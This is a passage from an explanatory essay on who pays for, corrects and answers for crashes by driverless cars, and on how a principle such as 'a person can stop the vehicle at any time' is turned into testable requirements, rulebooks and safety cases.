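Responsibility for **paying** is the easiest to assign. Under German law, the keeper of a vehicle usually has to compensate the people it injures even if nobody was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, not that its maker was negligent, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product's safety. The woman hit beside the delivery van could receive compensation under such laws even if nobody could have foreseen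 what the car had learned.

Whoever can change the car's behaviour is responsible for correcting it. California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for this purpose since 1 July 2026. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure.

1. A police officer sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and may tell its remote operator that a notice is coming.
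2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, gives it to a company representative at the scene or sends it to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.
4. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The DMV then reviews the incident. According to an explanation quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, the notices go to the manufacturer because it is responsible for correcting what the car does. A notice can lead to a change in every car that runs the same software, whereas an ordinary ticket punishes one driver and may make that driver more careful. The weakness of the procedure is that it relies on companies to forward complaints about themselves, although the police could presumably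 reveal any that a company didn't forward.

**Blame** requires that somebody knew, or should have known, about a danger and could have acted differently. Several people at Uber arguably meet this test, as does Vasquez. Perhaps nobody does in the delivery van case.

The subordination principle requires that somebody pay and somebody correct the car after every crash, but not that somebody always be to blame. If it required a culprit every time, the easiest way to satisfy it would be to put a person in the car and blame them.

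But investigators still have to look for wrongdoing, because having to pay compensation may not be enough to make a company fix the problem. Suppose it would cost the company $100 million to remove the delivery van rule and others like it, and it expects to pay $50 million in compensation if it leaves them in place. A company that cared only about money would leave them. The threat of punitive damages or a lost permit can give such a company a financial reason to remove them.

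### Can a company be the person who answers?

Under most of these laws, a company is responsible. The law treats companies as persons for many purposes, so this meets, in a literal sense, the demand for somebody to answer for the harm. A company is also usually better able than an individual to pay compensation and fix the problem. Vasquez could not have compensated Herzberg's family for their loss, and she had no power to change Uber's software.

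Blame is harder to assign. Sparrow rejects punishing a machine because it can't suffer, but a company can't suffer either. Its shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and may pass some of it on to customers. Unlike a machine, though, a company acts through people, who can explain their decisions, feel ashamed of them and go to prison for them. Corporate liability therefore seems to satisfy the principle only if it can hold those people responsible when they have done wrong. Uber's private settlement did not do that, and the public learned about the company's decisions mainly from the NTSB.

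One way to ensure that a person answers for the harm is to appoint someone in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous military robots do. The head of a robotaxi company could do the same for its cars. Victims would then know whom to confront, and the executive would have a strong reason to ask awkward questions before a launch.

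But a person can accept blame without deserving it. A company could give somebody an impressive title but no power, and pay them to accept blame in advance for any crash. That person would be a moral crumple zone. The arrangement works only if the person who accepts the blame can also keep the cars off the road. It would be fairer still to hold them liable for their own negligence instead of for every crash. This comes close to the tracing condition of meaningful human control, which requires somebody who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

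Requiring a named individual to be responsible can do harm if that person is too junior. A remote assistant who approves a manoeuvre after a few seconds of video, or a German technical supervisor who relies on data selected by the vehicle, would be easy to blame for a fatal mistake. After the Tempe crash, the safety driver was prosecuted, but the people who had decided that she should work alone were not.

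## How is the principle turned into requirements that can be tested?

The sentence "humans should remain in control" is too vague to program a brake controller from. An engineer needs to know which humans should have control, what kind of control and in what conditions, and an inspector needs to know what would count as a failure. Legislators usually leave those details to others, who expand the short principle into a specification of many pages.

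### From a norm to a rule

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, traced this process through American documents from 2012 to 2018. They compared autonomous weapons, for which the Department of Defense required human judgement, with automated vehicles, for which the Department of Transportation had stopped assuming that the driver would be human. In both fields they found two kinds of control. A person has direct control if they can intervene while the system operates, with a "finger on the button" or "hands on the wheel". People have indirect control, or control by design, if they decide in advance how the system will behave and test it until they can trust it.

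| | Weapons | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The weapon must finish an attack in the time its operator intended, or else stop or ask for further input | Some states required a licensed person in the driver's seat, ready to take over; California accepted a remote operator |
| Control by design | Legal review, checks of hardware and software, realistic trials, training | Some states required the car to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, obey traffic law and record data before a crash |

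The legal review of weapons is fairly precise. The reviewer asks whether a treaty or customary law prohibits the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. Other parts of the norm never became as precise.

- The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate".
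- It lets operators override a weapon without any guidance on when they should. Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. similarly required a driver who was ready to take over, but did not specify for which tasks or in what conditions.
- Officials could waive both the technical tests and the finger on the button for an "urgent military operational need", which the directive also leaves undefined. Only the legal review was binding in every case.
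- Nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning.
- Standards bodies were writing standards for AI before they had agreed on basic terms.

Firlej and Taeihagh also found that the states were mainly interested in safety. Where states allowed cars without a human driver, they wrote rules about permits, crash notification and data recorders, but did not ask designers to preserve any human judgement. Some of those rules have since changed, but the tendency is understandable, because an inspector can check for a data recorder more easily than judge whether people have enough say over the car.

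### Nine words about stopping

The rule "A person can stop the vehicle at any time" needs more detail before an inspector can check it. The table shows one way to add that detail for a driverless taxi, using illustrative figures.

| What the sentence leaves open | A requirement that an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Who may give the order | Anyone on board, without a phone or an account |
| By what control | A raised button within reach of every seat, which works even if the screen fails |
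| How fast | Braking starts within half a second, and the taxi stops within 40 metres from 50 km/h on a dry, level road |
| Into what state | Stationary, with hazard lights on and doors that open; the taxi moves again only when somebody on board agrees |
| With what exceptions | None, unless a published list includes them |

Each row involves a choice that somebody could dispute. Police officers also need to give orders other than "stop". In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed a list of examples for the UN rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the list includes pulling over, giving way, moving out of the way, avoiding a certain road and not overtaking. An officer might give these instructions with lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs, so each type of signal would need its own test.

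The word "stop" is also ambiguous. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) report in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch, or "big red button", that returned control to the driver. A taxi with no steering wheel cannot hand control to anyone, so its button has to make the car bring itself to rest.

The distance in the table is how far the car travels after somebody presses the button. It equals *v* × *d* + *v*² / 2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *d* is the delay before braking starts and *a* is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, *v* is 13.9 metres per second.

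| Deceleration | Braking time | Braking distance | Distance with a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 4.6 seconds | 32 metres | 39 metres |
| 5 m/s² | 2.8 seconds | 19 metres | 26 metres |
| 8 m/s² | 1.7 seconds | 12 metres | 19 metres |

Braking at 3 m/s² is firm but tolerable. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the vehicle 20 metres sooner but might injure a passenger without a seat belt or cause a rear-end collision. A designer could offer both, for example by having the vehicle brake at the lower rate after one press and at the higher rate if the passenger holds the button down. The half-second delay adds 7 metres, so the requirement has to limit the delay as well as set the braking rate.

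### Stopping on a railway line

Suppose the taxi is approaching a level crossing. The dangerous zone around the track is 10 metres long and the taxi is 5 metres long. The taxi needs 39 metres to stop, so if the passenger presses the button when its front is between 24 and 39 metres from the zone, it will stop at least partly inside the zone. At 50 km/h the taxi covers that stretch in about a second. An exception that applied only to cars already on the crossing would not cover this case, so the rule has to refer to where the car would stop.

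In this case the taxi could brake harder and stop before the track. But if it is already halfway across and travelling at 10 km/h, it would stop in less than 3 metres, on the track, so it has to keep going. The requirement therefore needs an exception, such as "if stopping would leave any part of the vehicle on a railway track, it must stop at the first point clear of the track".

This is sensible, but it takes some authority away from the passenger, because the software now determines what counts as a railway track. On a street with tram rails set into the road, a taxi that applied the exception too literally might drive on for a kilometre before it was clear of the track. The passenger may also have a reason to stop immediately that the car cannot detect, such as a friend's coat caught in the door. Designers would soon want exceptions for other awkward stopping places besides level crossings,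 such as tunnels, junctions and motorway lanes, until the software chose where to stop whenever a passenger told the car to.

A limit on distance would preserve much of the passenger's authority. If no exception could extend the journey by more than 100 metres, the taxi could easily clear an ordinary level crossing, but could not follow tram rails across town. However, it would sometimes have to stop in a bad place, such as a long tunnel. The taxi should also tell the passenger immediately that it has accepted the order, because a passenger who feels no braking may assume the button is broken.

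Gerdes and Thornton hold that ultimate authority must lie with either the machine or the human. That may be right for driving decisions in the last second before a crash, but authority over stopping can be divided, with the passenger deciding that the car will stop and the software having limited control over where.

Designers can also shorten the list of exceptions by restricting where the vehicle goes. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) describes driverless metros that run on tracks separated from people and other traffic, while control-room staff monitor them continuously. An engineer writing a stop command for a metro has far fewer kinds of location to consider than one writing it for a road vehicle.

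### Costs and constraints

The software needs all these priorities in a form it can calculate with. Gerdes and Thornton describe two. A *cost* is a penalty that the software adds up for each path the car could take, before choosing the path with the lowest total. Their simplest example is

*J* = *C*₁ × (sum of squared distances from the intended path) + *C*₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

where *J* is the total cost and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are weights that the engineer picks. Raising *C*₂ makes the car steer more smoothly but follow the path less exactly. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results.

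A *constraint* rules out a path, whatever its other merits. Constraints have been compared to deontological ethics, which treats some actions as forbidden or required in themselves. An engineer could instead penalize hitting a pedestrian a million times more heavily than a sharp turn of the wheel, but such a large difference in weights can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme actions.

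Constraints can also conflict. In one simulation, Gerdes and Thornton placed an obstacle in the car's lane. When they forbade the car to cross either edge of the lane, it stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. They solved this with a *soft constraint*, which normally holds but becomes a very large penalty if no path satisfies every constraint. The car could then pass on the left if that lane was clear, or use the hard shoulder if it was safe.

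Whether an engineer treats a stop command as a constraint or as a penalty makes a large difference. Suppose each second of delay carries a penalty of 1 point and blocking a lane carries 20. The taxi will then drive on for up to 20 seconds, or 278 metres at 50 km/h, to reach a lay-by. If a software update halves the penalty for delay, it will drive on for up to 40 seconds. Under this design, the passenger's order is one preference among several, and its strength depends on a number that passengers don't see.

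A constraint comes closer to what people mean by authority, because a smoother or quicker trip cannot outweigh it. But if the constraint is soft, a hidden number still determines the outcome when it conflicts with another constraint.

Gerdes and Thornton also show how engineers can make a moral rule testable by narrowing it. They adapt Asimov's laws into a ranking that gives top priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, followed by other vehicles and then objects. The ranking refers to collisions instead of harm because the car's sensors can categorize what they detect much better than its software can predict injuries. They accept that the ranking will not always produce the best result. For example, a car would hit a van hard to avoid brushing against a cyclist.

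### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at the self-driving company nuTonomy present a method for making such rankings explicit. Each rule scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. A *rulebook* is a set of these rules in order of priority. If the ranking is complete, the software compares outcomes on the highest rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

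In one example, a taxi is crawling across the track when its passenger presses the button. It has three options. The rules are in order of priority from left to right.

| Option | Seconds standing on the track | Seconds until the taxi stops | Seconds blocking the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Stop just past the track | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Drive on to a lay-by | 0 | 40 | 0 |

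Stopping at once does worst on the highest-ranked rule. The other two options tie on that rule, and stopping just past the track does better on the next one, so the taxi stops there. Swapping the last two rules would make the taxi drive to the lay-by instead.

A strict ranking can also give absurd results, because it would justify blocking the road for an hour to stop one second sooner. Engineers can avoid this with a threshold. For instance, Censi and colleagues' rule about passing obstacles scores zero once the car leaves enough room. If the stop rule scored zero for delays under 45 seconds, the taxi would again choose the lay-by. A threshold can therefore change the outcome as much as a new ranking, although it looks like a technical detail.

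The ranking may also put the company's interests first. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planning software false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. With a rulebook that treated all collisions alike, the software swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook instead gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the software kept the car in its lane, where the impact would be faster. There are good reasons not to swerve into oncoming traffic, but this rulebook ranked avoiding liability above reducing the speed of the crash.

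Censi and colleagues think engineers should not make such choices. They want national or global regulations, based on public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. Their production software had about 15 rules, but they estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

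They also prove that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook preserves all its existing preferences between outcomes, but adding one higher up may overturn them. If manufacturers had already written their rulebooks when a parliament created a right to stop the car, engineers could either add that right at the bottom, where every other rule would outrank it, or add it near the top and test the car again. This is a strong practical reason to include human authority in the rulebook from the start.

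Rulebooks show the public which aim comes first more clearly than a single total score does. But they evaluate only what happens on the road, so they can't capture whether the passenger knew about the button or whether anyone at the company understood the ranking they approved.

### Matching authority to ability

Frank Flemisch, who studies human-machine cooperation, and his colleagues proposed that neither people nor machines should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. Ability includes information, tools and time as well as skill. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, a later chapter by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, connects these ideas with meaningful human control.

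The rule is useful for finding bad arrangements.

- A passenger who may stop the taxi but cannot reach the button has authority without ability.
- A remote assistant who takes the blame for a late stop but can only answer the car's questions has responsibility without authority.
- A driver may become responsible before they are able to drive. Calvert and colleagues cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds, so a fixed limit of 10 seconds would be unfair to the slowest drivers.

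But the rule doesn't guarantee that anybody has control. It still holds if a passenger can't stop the car, isn't allowed to, and isn't blamed for anything. A specification also has to require that some person has the authority and the ability to control the car.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, used the tracking and tracing conditions to derive four properties that designers should aim for, including Flemisch's rule. In the taxi, these properties would work roughly as follows.

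1. People define where the system *ought* to operate, as well as where it can. The taxi might be able to carry a six-year-old alone, but its operator could forbid this because the child may not know when to press the button.
2. The people and the system have compatible pictures of the situation. The passenger knows that "stop" may mean "stop once clear of the track", and the software allows for accidental presses.
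3. Authority, ability and responsibility match.
4. Records connect what the system does with human decisions. The person who approves the level-crossing exception knows that they are responsible for it, and an investigator can trace a late stop back to that approval.

These properties cover much that cost functions and rulebooks leave out. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe them as necessary, not sufficient, and as matters of degree, without saying how much of each is enough. An inspector could use the properties to find gaps in a specification, but not to decide whether a car fails.

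Calvert and colleagues say that the abstract principles of meaningful human control have slowed work to put it into practice. In case the system's priorities differ from people's, they suggest adding a safety buffer, such as extra time for a handover or a request for confirmation. Whether a buffer helps depends on the command. Extra time would help a driver who has to take over, but a stop button would be worse if it asked a frightened passenger to confirm the order.

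### Showing that a car complies

The most direct evidence comes from scenario tests, in which somebody presses the button and measures what happens. Engineers would need 720 combinations to test the taxi at five speeds, on four road surfaces and three gradients, in six kinds of place, by day and by night, and running each combination ten times would take 7,200 runs.

If every run succeeded, the engineers could be about 95 per cent confident that the button fails less than once in 2,400 presses, provided the runs were independent and typical of real use. If a fleet gave 500,000 rides a week and passengers pressed the button on one ride in a thousand, a failure rate of one in 2,400 would mean about one failure every five weeks. Simulation makes many more runs practical, but it can't reveal a fault that its model of the car leaves out. This is one reason the UN rules adopted in 2026 combine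 virtual, track and real-world tests, as GlobalAutoRegs describes.

Logs provide evidence from actual journeys. Firlej and Taeihagh report that California and Tennessee required a recording of the automated system's status and the car's speed, direction and location before a crash. That would help establish who or what was driving. For a stop command, though, the recording should begin when somebody presses the button. Otherwise, there could be no record of a car failing to obey the command unless it crashed. The log should also show when braking began, which exception applied and which software version was running.

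A safety case combines such evidence into an argument. For the taxi, the manufacturer might claim that anyone on board can stop it, and support this with four narrower claims:

- passengers can find and use the button, according to trials with people of different ages and disabilities;
- the signal gets through even if a component fails, according to fault tests;
- the taxi stops in time, according to track tests; and
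- exceptions are rare and justified, according to the logs.

An inspector can then challenge the weakest claim instead of accepting an average. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander want safety cases to also cover ethics, including informed consent and who accepts which risks. For the level-crossing exception, the manufacturer would have to explain who agreed that the taxi may drive on after a passenger has ordered it to stop.

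The UN rules are long, but they still need interpretation. Their drafters wrote a separate guidance document to explain them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

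### What resists testing

Some parts of the subordination principle remain vague even after people try to turn them into requirements. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021), in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, draw on their work on self-driving cars to list ethical requirements for robots and suggest an approach to each. For reliability, they suggest separate measures for hardware, sensors and software, which engineers can develop into tests. For freedom and autonomy, they suggest that regulations determine people's freedom of choice, and that somebody determine and communicate how much control people have. The latter suggestion doesn't require that people have any control, so a taxi could meet it by accurately telling its passengers they had none.

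When an aim is hard to measure, such as keeping a driver attentive, regulators have to test for something that usually accompanies it. A proposed amendment to the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns the wording of a criterion for whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving. A camera can check this, but a manufacturer could meet the criterion without keeping anyone attentive, much as drivers learned to pass hands-on-wheel checks by nudging the steering wheel.

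Adequate understanding is even harder to test. Tracing requires somebody who understands what the car can do, and the easiest evidence to get is a signed statement that a manager has read the test results. A better test would describe situations the manager has not seen, ask what the car will do in each, and compare the answers with what the car actually does. The test wouldn't show that the manager would delay a launch if the answers were alarming, but it would be much harder to pass without understanding the car.

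The stop button could have the same problem. If a regulator judged companies by how rarely passengers pressed it, a company could improve its score by driving more smoothly or by hiding the button. The regulator could discourage hiding it by also asking a sample of passengers to point to the button after their ride. But no set of measurements will cover everything. A company could meet every requirement in this specification and still charge passengers €20 each time they stopped the car. The original nine words should stay in the law beside the specification so that a regulator can object to the fee.
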